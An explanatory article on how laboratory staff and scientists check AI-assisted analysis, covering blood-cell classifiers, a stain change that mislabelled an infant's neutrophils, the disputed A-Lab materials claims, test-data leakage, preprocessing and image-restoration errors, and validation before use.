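# How laboratory staff and scientists check AI-assisted analysis and learn to detect its errors

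## What AI does in a laboratory and what counts as an error

Laboratories analyse material such as blood, tissue or cultured cells and report findings about it, such as that a patient has too little haemoglobin or that cells make more of one protein than they did a month ago. This takes measurement, classification, interpretation and a final decision to release the result. Software now has a part in all of these steps. Some of it follows rules that people wrote, and some, usually called artificial intelligence (AI), learned its task from examples. Checking AI-assisted analysis means finding out when the output is wrong, preferably before anyone acts on it.

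Laboratories hand work to software mainly because of the volume of tests. In *How laboratory medicine will change in the near future*, Giesriegl, Mrazek and Cadamuro compare the numbers of staff and test results at the University Hospital Salzburg from 2014 to 2023 and conclude that only automation let the department keep up. In *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, Çinpolat (2026) reports a load of around 270,000 tests a month at a 535-bed Turkish university hospital.

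### From a blood tube to a report

A doctor orders a blood count and a chemistry panel for a patient who is tired and bruises easily, and a nurse fills and labels two tubes. The blood-count tube contains EDTA, a salt that stops blood from clotting. Errors can occur even at this stage if a label carries another patient's name or red cells burst and spill their contents into the sample. Software has begun to screen for these problems. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes an image model that recognised burst red cells with 97% accuracy on 21,000 test samples.

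An analyser then counts the cells and measures substances such as potassium, calcium and glucose. If the count looks odd, the laboratory spreads a drop of blood on a glass slide and photographs it. *Hematopathology Practice in the Digital Era* describes two devices, from CellaVision and Scopio, that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for this. Their software sorts the photographed cells by type and displays them in a gallery for a person to look through.

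The next step is to release the results. Çinpolat's hospital used a set of rules to release 71% of results without human review, a practice known as autoverification. Only 21% of tubes had every result released this way, so a specialist still reviewed at least one result from about four in five tubes. Finally, the doctor has to explain the results to the patient. Armitage (2025), in *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results*, reports that Stanford Health Care uses a language model to draft that message, which a physician reviews and edits before sending.

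### From cultured cells to a finding

A research sample goes through more steps, with fewer people involved. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MSRyzen*, analysed public data on heart-muscle cells grown from human stem cells to see which proteins change as the cells mature. In the usual method, described in *ProFormer*, researchers cut the proteins into short pieces (peptides), separate them in a liquid column, weigh them in a mass spectrometer, break them, and weigh the fragments. Nobody observes a protein directly, so software infers its identity from the fragments. According to *Better Inputs, Better Learning*, trained models have succeeded at predicting how a peptide will break and when it will leave the column.

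The output is a list of identifications at a chosen false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The list becomes a table of protein amounts, and statistical analysis of that table leads to a conclusion. In Liao and colleagues' system, a language-model agent plans and runs all these steps from a typed request. It found 2,916 groups of proteins at both day 30 and day 59, of which 71 had increased and 83 had decreased. The agent selected 11 candidates for follow-up and clearly detected three of them when it analyzed intact proteins.

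By default, the agent tunes its settings to get as many identifications as possible at a fixed false discovery rate, but this does not necessarily produce more correct identifications. On one bacterial sample, tuning raised the number of distinct protein forms from 672 to 955, yet 152 of the original 672 were missing from the new list. Both lists had a stated false discovery rate of 1%. The researchers inspected spectra and judged the new identifications sound, which is reassuring but does not provide an independent count of the false ones.

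The 154 changed proteins passed a "nominal" threshold, which normally means one not corrected for making thousands of comparisons at once. At the customary cut-off of 0.05, about 146 of 2,916 comparisons would pass by chance even if nothing had changed, though a further filter on the size of the change removes some of those.

### Rules, trained models and language models

The three kinds of software in these two stories fail differently, so it pays to keep them apart.

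A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote. One of Çinpolat's rules holds back a result if potassium is above 7 mmol/L and, in the same patient, calcium is below 8 mg/dL, magnesium is below 1.2 mg/dL or the enzyme alkaline phosphatase is below 50 U/L. The EDTA in a blood-count tube is a potassium salt that binds calcium and magnesium, so if some of it gets into the chemistry tube, potassium rises sharply and the other three fall. Anyone can read this rule, dispute it and work out what it will miss. For example, it would miss a trace of EDTA that raises a dangerously low potassium of 2.9 mmol/L to an ordinary-looking 4.0.

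Developers train a model by feeding in labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, so nobody writes the condition. *Evaluating AI in leukocyte classification* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a model against 15 specialists in cell morphology. The model sorts white blood cells in an analyser from Mindray, which employs some of the paper's authors. It classified 95.97% of 19,174 cells from 104 patients correctly, and only one specialist did better. The model gives each cell a set of scores. For one difficult cell, it gave 0.62 to "promyelocyte" and 0.37 to "myelocyte", two neighbouring stages in the growth of a white cell. The program contains no line that a specialist could read to find out why.

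Language models produce text or computer code piece by piece from learned probabilities. The wording of a request can change the answer, and the same request can give different answers on different days. Tavolara, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Workflow Efficiency in Flow Cytometry Reporting with LLMs*, trained a language model at the Mayo Clinic to draft the written interpretation of a 34-result immune-cell panel. The model cut reporting time by 29%, although that figure comes from one pathologist and 20 reports. Researchers also use language models to write the analysis itself. In *Agentic AI uncovers conserved cross-tissue protein co-abundance programs inaccessible to single-dataset analysis* (2026), agents write and run the code that builds protein networks, then retrieve literature and describe what the networks mean.

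A language model's output also depends on what else is in the request, which makes its accuracy harder to measure. In *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, Ye, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave three models from mid-2025 the blood counts of 100 patients with blood diseases, chosen because the counts showed characteristic patterns. GPT-5's first-choice diagnosis matched the final one in 93 cases, but in only 79 when the request left out the doctor's initial suspicion. Newer models may well do better both with and without it. When a doctor does include a suspected diagnosis, the model's answer may partly reflect it, so it is not a fully independent second opinion.

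### Random and systematic error

Suppose a sample contains exactly 5.00 mmol/L of glucose, and an analyser measures it ten times:

5.38, 5.41, 5.40, 5.42, 5.39, 5.40, 5.37, 5.43, 5.41, 5.39

The ten readings agree closely with one another. Their mean is 5.40, and their standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, is 0.018, or about 0.3% of the mean. But all ten are about 8% too high.

The small differences between the readings are random error, or imprecision: scatter between repeated results on the same sample. The 0.40 that they have in common is systematic error, or bias, which pushes results the same way each time. In symbols, each reading is

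reading = true value + *b* + *e*

where *b* is the bias, the same in every reading, and *e* is a fresh random amount, as often negative as positive. In an average of *n* readings the *e*'s mostly cancel, and what remains of them shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The bias is in every reading, so it is in the average too. If σ is the standard deviation of the scatter, the expected squared error of the average is

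*b*² + σ²/*n*

For the ten glucose readings, bias contributes 0.16 and scatter contributes about 0.00003. A thousand more readings would reduce only the contribution from scatter.

An analyser with no bias and a standard deviation of 0.40 would look much worse on the same sample, with ten readings running from perhaps 4.4 to 5.6. But their average would typically be only about 0.13 from the true value, and the average of a hundred readings about 0.04. Averaging more readings therefore reduces this analyser's error, but it makes the biased analyser's wrong result look more certain. The usual 95% interval around the mean of the biased analyser's ten readings runs from 5.39 to 5.41, and more readings would narrow it further around the wrong value.

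People naturally repeat a test when the result is surprising, but a repeat on the same biased analyser can reproduce the error. A fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L or more counts as diabetes. If a patient's true value is 6.6 but the analyser reads 7.1, a second sample tested on the same machine the next morning appears to confirm the diagnosis.

The distinction also applies to software that sorts things into classes. If a model labels five myelocytes as promyelocytes and five promyelocytes as myelocytes, the mistakes cancel and the patient's totals are correct. If it labels ten myelocytes as promyelocytes, the earlier stage, and makes no opposite mistakes, the promyelocyte count is ten too high, and photographing more cells from the same slide will not fix it. Xu and colleagues found a tendency of this kind on borderline cells, where the model chose the earlier stage and people chose the later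 one.

Repeating an analysis is an even weaker check on a trained model than on an analyser. A trained model normally gives the same answer for the same image, so a second run adds no information. Language models do vary from run to run, so comparing runs can reveal occasional errors, but not errors the model makes every time.

Bias in research often comes from how the work was organised. Basak (2026), in *AI and Machine Learning for Proteomics-Driven Drug Discovery*, warns that the largest pattern in a protein dataset may reflect instrument drift or the batch in which samples were run, rather than biology. If a laboratory ran all its young cells in March and all its mature cells in April, instrument drift would look like maturation. Running more samples on the same schedule would make the false finding more statistically significant.

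Models can also inherit bias from their input measurements. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe an experiment in which Yesil and colleagues added 26 plausible combinations of measurement bias to the inputs of a sepsis-prediction model. The model's performance shifted by varying amounts, but none of the shifts were statistically significant, so the effect was modest in this case.

### The reference standard

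The glucose example gave the true value, but real samples do not come with one. To claim that a tool is wrong, people must compare its output with another answer, called the reference standard. For glucose, this can be the result of a slower, more exact method. For a photograph of a cell, it is usually expert opinion, which is also uncertain.

Xu and colleagues took more trouble over this than most. Three senior specialists from one hospital, with 15 to 35 years of experience, trained together on the criteria and then labelled every cell separately. Two votes against one settled a disagreement. Where all three differed, the team excluded the case and put the disagreement down to faulty images. Agreement among the three was nearly perfect, with a kappa of 0.98. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

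κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who agree on 90% of cells, when guessing alone would give 60%, have a kappa of 0.75.

Yet the 15 other morphologists and the model did not all agree on any of the 75 promyelocytes. On the cell that scored 0.62 and 0.37, nine morphologists agreed with the reference standard and six with the model, so counting the model as wrong there is close to a convention. The reference standard also came from people, who lean towards later stages on borderline cells, so some of the model's apparent lean towards earlier stages may reflect their bias. A kappa of 0.98 among three colleagues with the same training does not rule this out, because, as with the ten glucose readings, close agreement is compatible with a shared bias.

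In some tasks, experts do not agree closely even with themselves. In *CW-NET for multitype cell detection and classification in bone marrow examination*, two examiners labelled bone-marrow cells twice, a week apart, and each examiner's two sets of labels agreed with kappas of 0.61 and 0.79. The AI model's kappas with the examiners were 0.82 and 0.91. When a model agrees with its labellers more closely than they agree with themselves, a still higher score mostly means that it imitates them better.

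*WHO/ICC Classification for Myelodysplastic Neoplasms/Syndromes Performs Better for Subtype Cytomorphological Diagnosis?* examined how well observers agreed on the share of blasts, the most immature cells, in patients' blood. Agreement was only 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was worst for shares of 2–4%. Chance may explain part of the disagreement. If 3% of the cells are blasts, a count of 200 cells should find six, but chance alone will often give anything from two to eleven. Counting more cells reduces this variation, but it doesn't help when observers disagree about which cells are blasts.

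What counts as an error sometimes depends on which of two defensible reference standards is used. Tavolara and colleagues scored their drafts against both the laboratory values and the pathologists' own reports. When the laboratory values are the standard, leaving an abnormal value out of the report is an error of omission. But preparing the sample can lose some of the rarer B cells and make their absolute counts falsely low, so a pathologist who knows this may sensibly leave out a low count.

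An AI tool can also bias the labels used to evaluate it. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad cite a system already in clinical use whose suggestions had influenced the people labelling new cases. Those labels were then used to retrain the system and affected how well the next version appeared to perform. Their proposed remedy is a separate set of cases that people review independently.

### The layers of checking

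No single check catches every error, so laboratories use several. ADLM's *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, a policy report from an American professional body for the field, argues that the checks laboratories already apply to instruments should extend to AI. ADLM has an interest in promoting the profession's importance, but the checks are old and well tried. The glucose analyser that reads 8% high shows what each can do.

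- **Tests before use.** Validation establishes by experiment that a method is fit for its purpose, and verification confirms locally that it performs as claimed; comparison with a more exact method at this stage would expose the 8%.
- **Known answers.** A control sample with a value of 5.00 that reads 5.40 gives the bias away, even if every patient result looks ordinary.
- **Monitoring over time.** Plotting the control results day after day shows when an analyser that used to be right began to drift.
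- **Review of single results.** A specialist who looks at one patient's 5.40 will almost certainly pass it, since it is a perfectly plausible glucose, and people tend to accept what a machine gives them anyway.
- **Investigation.** Once somebody has found the error, the laboratory has to work out what caused it, when it started, and which patients received a wrong result in the meantime.

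## How automated analysis goes wrong and what traces it leaves

A glucose analyser that reads 8% high is wrong by the same proportion on every sample. Software that learned from examples seldom makes such uniform errors. It can classify thousands of ordinary cells correctly but misclassify nearly every cell of one type, or it can work well until the laboratory opens a new bottle of stain. A single wrong answer may look normal, but traces of the error appear when someone compares the answers with each other or with the raw data.

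### When the samples change

A model that sorts blood cells keeps applying what it learned from its training images even if the colours of the cells later change. Such a change is an example of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it now receives. The output usually includes no warning of the shift.

The College of American Pathologists' podcast episode *Horror Stories in Pathology Informatics* (June 2026) recounts a real case, with some details changed to protect the people involved. A ten-month-old boy with three days of intermittent fever came to an emergency department with a suspected infection. His blood count showed no neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria, and too many eosinophils, which normally rise with allergies and parasites. In an infant, a neutrophil count of zero can mean leukaemia or failing bone marrow. Doctors gave him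 high-dose intravenous antibiotics, admitted him to children's oncology and scheduled a bone-marrow biopsy for the next day.

The next morning his count was normal, and so was a repeat. He spent another night under observation on a general ward and went home healthy.

The laboratory traced the error to its slides, which had been prepared with a new formulation of the stain. Neutrophils and eosinophils both have lobed nuclei and many granules, and they differ mainly in the colour of the granules, which are purple in neutrophils and bright red in eosinophils. The new stain changed the colours, and the analyser's AI labelled neutrophils as eosinophils. Staff had examined slides with the new stain by eye and found them fine, but nobody had checked whether the analyser still gave the same labels. A technologist reviewing the boy's cells noticed the mislabelling and began a correction, but was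 interrupted by an urgent test and did not finish it. The system then accepted a final result with the neutrophil field blank.

The new stain affected every slide, but the correction was left unfinished only once. Repeating the test therefore helped, presumably because somebody completed the correction the next morning. If the staff had missed the mislabelling altogether, a second slide would have repeated the error, as the second glucose test did on the biased analyser.

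About 40% of the cells needed relabelling, whereas staff usually changed only a few. The boy's surplus of eosinophils also matched his shortfall of neutrophils. A swap between two similar-looking classes is a typical trace of distribution shift, because a small change in colour pushes cells across the nearest boundary. Everyone whose blood was treated with the new stain should have had a surplus of eosinophils before correction, so a daily chart of the analyser's uncorrected eosinophil share would have jumped when the stain changed.

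Richard Davis, the pathologist who presented the case, recommends validating a new stain with the algorithm as well as by eye. He also suggests that the system should require a value for neutrophils, even if it is zero. That might have made this technologist stop and think, but it would not help a colleague who believed the labels and entered zero.

A model's stated confidence also offers little protection against errors. Davis's host, Alexis Carter, recalls an experiment in which MIT researchers slightly altered a picture of a cat. People still saw a cat, but Google's image software labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence. Stain suppliers aren't trying to fool the software as the MIT researchers were, so the example shows that such errors are possible but not that they are common.

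### Samples outside the known categories

A laboratory sometimes gives a tool something that its developers never included: a rare cell type, a parasite, a speck of dried stain. Many classifiers have to choose one of their categories anyway. They compute a raw score *z* for each category and turn the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of category *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all categories *j*

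Suppose a cell gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three cell types. The first type's share is 0.94, which looks like a confident identification. An object unlike anything in the training pictures might get −4, −7 and −8, and the first type's share would still be 0.94, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. A share of 0.94 therefore means that the first type matched better than the other two, but the match may still be poor.

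The model puts unknown objects in a known class. Someone who looks through the gallery of images for that class may notice that some do not resemble the rest, which cannot be seen from the class total. Developers can add an "unidentified" category, but they still have to train the model to recognize what belongs in it.

Errors are easier to detect when a program must reproduce the whole measurement rather than just name what is in the sample, because an unknown ingredient leaves part of the measurement unexplained. Software that identifies crystals works this way, although it has its own weakness.

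### How a powder pattern identifies a crystal

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in every direction. When X-rays hit it, reflections from successive layers of atoms reinforce each other only at angles where

λ = 2*d* sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. A powder contains grains that point in all directions, so a single scan records all the crystal's layer distances as a row of peaks. The plot usually shows intensity against 2θ. The peaks' positions depend on the layer distances, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. If the powder is a mixture, the peaks of its different crystals, or phases, overlap.

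To interpret the scan, researchers use Rietveld fitting. They start with a list of phases that may be present. A program calculates the pattern that this list would produce, compares it with the measured pattern at every angle, and adjusts the layer distances, proportions and peak widths until the difference is as small as possible. The usual measure of what remains is the weighted residual:

*R* = √[ Σ *w*(measured − calculated)² / Σ *w*(measured)² ]

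The weights *w* give more influence to the more precise readings. A low *R* means that the list can explain the pattern, but other lists might explain it too, and an analysis that considers only the expected answer will miss them.

### The A-Lab claim

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. The team chose structures absent from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which collects measured structures.

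A-Lab's robots mixed the starting powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and took an eight-minute scan. A neural network then proposed which phases were present. It had been trained on simulated patterns of the target and of known phases containing the same elements. A second program carried out the Rietveld fit. If the target seemed to make up more than half of the product, A-Lab counted the attempt as a success and moved on. Otherwise it tried another recipe.

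In each calculated structure, every position in the crystal belongs to a single element. Real crystals are often disordered, with two elements sharing a set of positions at random. The standard calculations cannot represent a position that is three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel, so the database contains only ordered versions. A target could therefore look new simply because the known compound was disordered.

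### The critique

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed 43 products, the 41 plus two that researchers had finished by hand, and concluded that none was new. A-Lab had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes, but they found at least one of four errors in 35 of those. In 18, the fit was too poor to support any conclusion. In 8, the structure in the fit was not the one the database had predicted. In 24, a disordered version was already known and the data gave no evidence for the ordered one. A-Lab identified three correctly, but they were already in the literature.

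One of their examples, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how an X-ray scan can distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one. The predicted crystal has magnesium and nickel in fixed places and repeats every 4.20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The usual copper X-rays have a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, so sin θ = 1.54 / (2 × 4.20) = 0.183 and there should be a peak at 2θ = 21.1°. If the two metals share their places at random, the layers halfway between are identical to the others and cancel that reflection completely. The measured pattern had no peak there, as expected for the random arrangement.

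The size of the repeating unit supported the same conclusion. Magnesium oxide repeats every 4.214 ångströms and nickel oxide every 4.172. The sample repeats every 4.203 ångströms, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's value to nickel oxide's, as expected for a random mixture with three magnesium atoms to one nickel. Chemists have studied such mixtures for years.

For a compound of lead, tin, antimony and oxygen, the X-ray scan could not show whether the tin and antimony atoms were ordered or disordered. X-rays scatter off electrons, and tin and antimony atoms have nearly the same number (50 and 51), so the two versions give almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues got a good fit with a disordered compound known since the 1980s, plus some tin oxide. A good fit to the ordered version would therefore not be evidence of a discovery.

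The critics had to reconstruct the data from published plots, and they say their own fits are not definitive. This limitation matters for close judgments about peak heights, but much less when a fit misses a large peak altogether.

According to Chemistry World (2024), when Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, first raised objections online, Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied with extra data in support of the results. Ceder accepted that a human could do a better refinement, but said that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. This is a fair description of the project, but the quality of the identifications was still the issue, because a laboratory has not achieved very much if it cannot reliably identify what it has made.

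### The correction and what remains in dispute

The team's response did not appear in the journal until January 2026, according to Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. *Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 40 reported successes from 57 targets. The team re-analysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 and called the other four inconclusive. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. The team now uses "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and has changed "novel materials" in the original paper's title to "inorganic materials".

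The 36 confirmed compounds are not the same 36 that the critics counted, which included Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ and the two products finished by hand. Dairaghi describes the fall from 41 to 36 as a 12% rate of misattribution, but this is too harsh because the four inconclusive identifications may be correct. X-ray diffraction alone cannot determine whether they are.

In the re-analysis, the team ran the test that the critics had asked for. For each pattern, it looked for known phases that could explain the peaks and compared their fit with the target's. In the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues state that none of the 36 patterns has a satisfactory fit without the target. This is much better evidence that the target is present than a good fit alone, but it does not show that the samples were pure, and the authors say that many contain prominent by-products.

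Both sides could accept most of the measurements and still disagree, because they define the target differently, and more X-ray data will not settle that difference. The authors count a disordered version as a success if it keeps the target's composition and crystal structure, so they count the random mixture of magnesium and nickel as Mg₃NiO₄. The critics count that mixture as a known material that somebody has made again.

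The dispute over the poor fits is more substantial, because there the critics proposed different compounds and not just different names. Their paper came out before the re-analysis, so it doesn't address the new fits. Measuring the elements in individual grains could settle some of these cases. The critics have won most of the argument about novelty. They say that nothing was new, and the authors have dropped their claim that everything was.

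These errors do more damage in an automated laboratory, because each result determines the next experiment. A-Lab stops working on a target once it has recorded a success, so a false success ends the search and nobody rechecks it. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the laboratory now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

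### Testing rival explanations

The remedy is to make the software look for other answers before it reports one. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program from Ceder's group that does this. A user enters a scan and the elements the sample may contain. Dara collects known phases made of those elements, fits them, then adds a second phase to the promising candidates and fits again. It keeps adding phases, normally up to five, as long as each one improves the fit enough to justify including it. It then lists every combination that fits about equally well.

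One sample contained lithium, sodium, aluminium, silicon, cobalt and oxygen. The program Dara found four explanations for its scan, with residuals between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four had the same two main phases, but the third could be silicon dioxide, a cobalt oxide or silicate, an aluminium cobalt oxide or a sodium cobalt oxide. Each of these has a strong peak near 36.5° that could account for the one in the scan. A program that reported only the explanation with the lowest residual would have left out the other three. The sensible next step is to measure which elements occur in the same grains.

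The team also tested Dara on 20 mixtures of known composition. It identified 18 correctly from two-minute scans and all 20 from eight-minute scans, while Jade, a widely used commercial program, identified 16 and 18. On products of real reactions, which were harder, Dara accounted for every peak in 15 of 20 patterns, a human expert in 16 and Jade in 7. However, the expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An analysis can also account for every peak and still be wrong, as the sample with four explanations shows.

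Dara can only test phases in its databases. It failed to identify a family of battery materials made of lithium, manganese, titanium and oxygen because the database had no reference structure for them. In such cases it tends to return nothing or a visibly poor fit, so the user can see that something is missing. It also sometimes proposes lithium or sodium metal, whose few strong peaks are easy to match. A chemist would dismiss these at once because both metals react quickly in air, but the program has no information about how the sample was made.

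### Test cases in the training data

Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ had to be excluded because A-Lab was supposed to be working on unfamiliar targets. When a target is in the training data, a successful recipe may be memorized, so it is weak evidence of how the system would handle a compound outside that data.

Testing a model on images it was trained on inflates its measured accuracy. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 images in a test were also in the training set. If the model gets all 200 right and 80% of the others, its measured accuracy is 84%, but a laboratory that buys it will see 80%.

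Exact copies of images shared between the training and test data are easy to find by comparing files, but near copies are harder to find. Two photographs of different cells from one patient share the stain, the microscope and the disease, so a model trained on one has an advantage when tested on the other. Careful developers therefore put all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set.

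When test cases leak into a model's training data, the trace is a drop in accuracy on fresh samples. Distribution shift also causes a drop, so the most informative fresh samples come from the same site and instrument as the training data, where little else has changed. If accuracy falls on these samples too, leakage is a likely explanation.

### Faulty preprocessing

Other software usually converts units, subtracts background, crops images or scales the numbers before a model receives the data. An error in any of these steps gives a sound model the wrong input.

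Scaling can introduce errors even though the usual procedure is reasonable. Protein laboratories often adjust every sample to the same total, which corrects for loading slightly more of one sample than another. For example, one sample might contain 100 proteins at 10 units each, for a total of 1,000. In a second sample, one protein has risen to 260 units and the other 99 have not changed, so the total is 1,250. The software multiplies every value by 0.8 to bring the total back to 1,000. This reduces the values for the 99 unchanged proteins from 10 to 8, so the results table wrongly shows that each fell by 20%.

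When almost all values shift in the same direction by the same proportion, the cause is more often a calculation error than a biological effect. Recalculating a few values by hand from the raw file will quickly expose the error, which anyone looking only at the finished table may mistake for a real result.

A filter that discards candidates early can do similar harm. In one of Dara's failures, the sample contained yttrium oxide and an yttrium iron oxide, which both have a peak near 20°. A quick peak-matching step attributed the peak to the yttrium iron oxide and gave low priority to other phases with a peak there. The program ended up with the wrong crystal form of yttrium oxide. But the full fit left a clearly unmatched peak near 20°, so a person looking at the plot could have caught the error.

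### Image restoration that invents structure

Bright light damages living cells, so biologists often photograph them in dim light, which makes the pictures grainy. Restoration software learns from pairs of grainy and clean images to predict the clean image from the grainy one. Where the grainy image contains little information, the software must base its prediction mostly on the images it was trained on.

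A simplified version for one pixel shows the effect:

restored = *w* × measured + (1 − *w*) × typical

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + σ²)

Here "typical" is the average brightness of such a pixel in the training images, *s* is how much its true brightness varies across those images, and σ is the noise. Real networks are far more complicated and also use the surrounding pixels, but their estimates move towards the typical value in the same way when an image is dim.

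Suppose the software trained on unbroken filaments with a typical brightness of 100 and an *s* of 10, and the noise is 30. Then *w* is 100 / (100 + 900) = 0.1. The new specimen has a broken filament, with a true brightness of 40 in the gap. On average, the restored value there is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 100 = 94, so the gap nearly disappears and the filament looks intact.

Restoring ten such exposures separately gives about 94 each time. If a researcher averages the ten raw exposures first, σ² falls from 900 to 90, *w* rises to 0.53, and software that allows for the lower noise returns about 68. A feature that changes this much with the amount of light depends a good deal on the training images. Researchers can also subtract the restored image from the average of many raw ones. A faithful restoration should leave only grain, but here the difference would show the outline of the gap. The most direct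 check is a long exposure of the same field, if the specimen can survive it.

### Matching traces to checks

A trace suggests a cause without proving it. A sudden rise in eosinophils, for example, may also mean that an allergy clinic has started sending samples to the laboratory.

| Cause | Trace | Check most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | One class grows at the expense of a look-alike, starting on a particular date | Run the same samples through the software before and after a change of stain, instrument or supplier |
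| Sample outside the known categories | Members of a class do not resemble each other, or part of the measurement stays unexplained | Include unfamiliar samples in tests and look through the images in each class |
| Fitting only the expected answer | Predicted peaks are missing, or known phases fit equally well | Fit the known alternatives too, then measure the elements |
| Test cases in the training data | Accuracy drops on fresh samples from the same site | Test on patients or compounds that were not in the training data |
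| Faulty preprocessing | Nearly all values move together, or a peak stays unmatched | Work through a few samples by hand from the raw file |
| Image restoration that invents structure | Features change with exposure, or structure remains after subtraction | Take a long exposure of the same field |

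## Testing a tool before it is used

If someone had stained a few blood samples with both the old and new stains and run them through the analyser, the laboratory would probably never have used the new stain on the ten-month-old boy's sample. Laboratories run such tests either as a full validation of the method or as a verification, which only confirms locally that a method validated elsewhere performs as claimed. Verification takes much less work, so laboratories care which of the two they must do.

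### Which of the two a laboratory owes

In the United States, the checks a laboratory must complete before reporting patient results from a new system depend mainly on whether it has modified the system. The federal rule is 42 CFR 493.1253, and eCFR's *Analytic Systems* gives its text as of August 2026. A laboratory that uses an unmodified system cleared or approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and reportable range, which is the span of values the system can measure. It must also check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. A laboratory that modifies the system or builds its own must establish these figures itself, and must also determine how small an amount the method can detect and which other substances interfere.

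The international standard for medical laboratories, ISO 15189, contains the same division. *Validation Guidance for medical laboratories* (2026), from Britain's Institute of Biomedical Science (IBMS), gives an example. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a UK laboratory wanted patients to take their own swabs for chlamydia and gonorrhoea, which the manufacturers' instructions did not cover. The laboratory had to validate this use even though nothing inside the machines had changed. A change of reagent, instrument or software calls for a partial validation, which is limited to whatever the change could affect and would have covered the stain.

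It is harder to say how much testing a laboratory should do on an AI tool that it buys and uses exactly as instructed. IBMS lists AI decision support among the new technologies that need validation, with extra attention to usability, the stability of the algorithm and whether its output is reproducible. Albert (2025) reports in the magazine CAP Today that American laboratories must fully validate a tool even if it has FDA approval. The text of the federal rule requires only verification of an unmodified system. Full validation is still sensible, because an image model's performance depends on the local stain, scanner and patients. The manufacturer's figures are therefore a weaker guide than they are for a glucose test, whose chemistry is much the same everywhere.

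### Designing the study

The University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston began using a prostate program from Ibex Medical Analytics in early 2025. The program analyses digital biopsy slides overnight and rates the probability of cancer in each as high, medium or low. The pathologist Harshwardhan Thaker described the local validation to Albert step by step.

A study starts from the tool's intended use, because a tool that works for one job may not work for another. In Galveston the program provides a second look, and pathologists still read every slide and can overrule it. If the hospital wanted to sign out low-probability slides without a pathologist reading them, it would need a new study with much stricter limits. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft European text on AI in drug manufacturing, makes an expert in the process responsible for describing the intended use. The description has to cover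 the data that the model will receive, including rare variations, and the inputs likely to cause errors.

Easy samples make a tool look better than it is. A random draw from the archive would have contained mostly ordinary cases, so Thaker's team chose 318 slides, 214 benign and 104 cancerous, including high and low grades, samples with only a little cancer, unusual variants and harmless tissue that resembles cancer. *Validation and verification of diagnostic tests* (2026), a draft guide from the UK Health Security Agency, describes two populations with equally many infected people. If more people in one of them are in the first days of infection, when their samples contain few microbes, the same test will miss more cases there.

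The test samples also have to be new to the model. Under the draft Annex 22, developers either collect test data after training has finished or split it off before training starts, and the people who train the model never get access to it. Developers also record how many times anyone has used the test data, because a team that keeps adjusting the model after testing it on the same data is gradually training it on that data.

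When data are scarce, developers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. *Preparing Data for Artificial Intelligence in Pathology with Clinical-Grade Performance* warns that this can still overestimate performance because all the parts come from the same centre. A hospital usually can't inspect a vendor's training data, but it can test the model on samples it collected after the vendor finished the model.

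The laboratory should fix its acceptance limits before it sees any results. The draft Annex 22 also requires limits at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so the laboratory must measure how well its staff do the job now. IBMS lets a laboratory adjust the limits after a failure if it can justify the change clinically. This leaves a loophole, because a laboratory could lower its limit from 95% to 92% after a tool scores 93%, and a test is very hard to fail if the limit can be lowered afterwards. The reasons for a change should have been just as good before the laboratory saw the score, and the report should still give the original limit.

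Then the laboratory compares the tool with the reference standard. Thaker reviewed each slide to confirm the original diagnosis, and the team ran the slides through the program. The readers who set the reference standard should not see the tool's answers, and those answers should not be used to set the standard. UKHSA calls a failure to keep the two separate incorporation bias, which makes any tool look more accurate than it is.

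When the tool and the reference standard disagree, the tool may be right. For example, a sensitive genetic test can find a microbe that failed to grow in culture. UKHSA suggests settling such disagreements with a third test and reporting the results both with and without this correction. But each disagreement already counts against the tool, so the third test can raise its score but not lower it. Testing only the disagreements also misses cases in which the tool and the reference standard made the same mistake. Using the third test on a random selection of the agreements as well would reveal some of these.

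Finally, the laboratory repeats some samples to measure precision. UKHSA asks for at least three repeats within one run and at least three spread over several days. For a measured quantity, the usual summary is the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = 100% × standard deviation / mean

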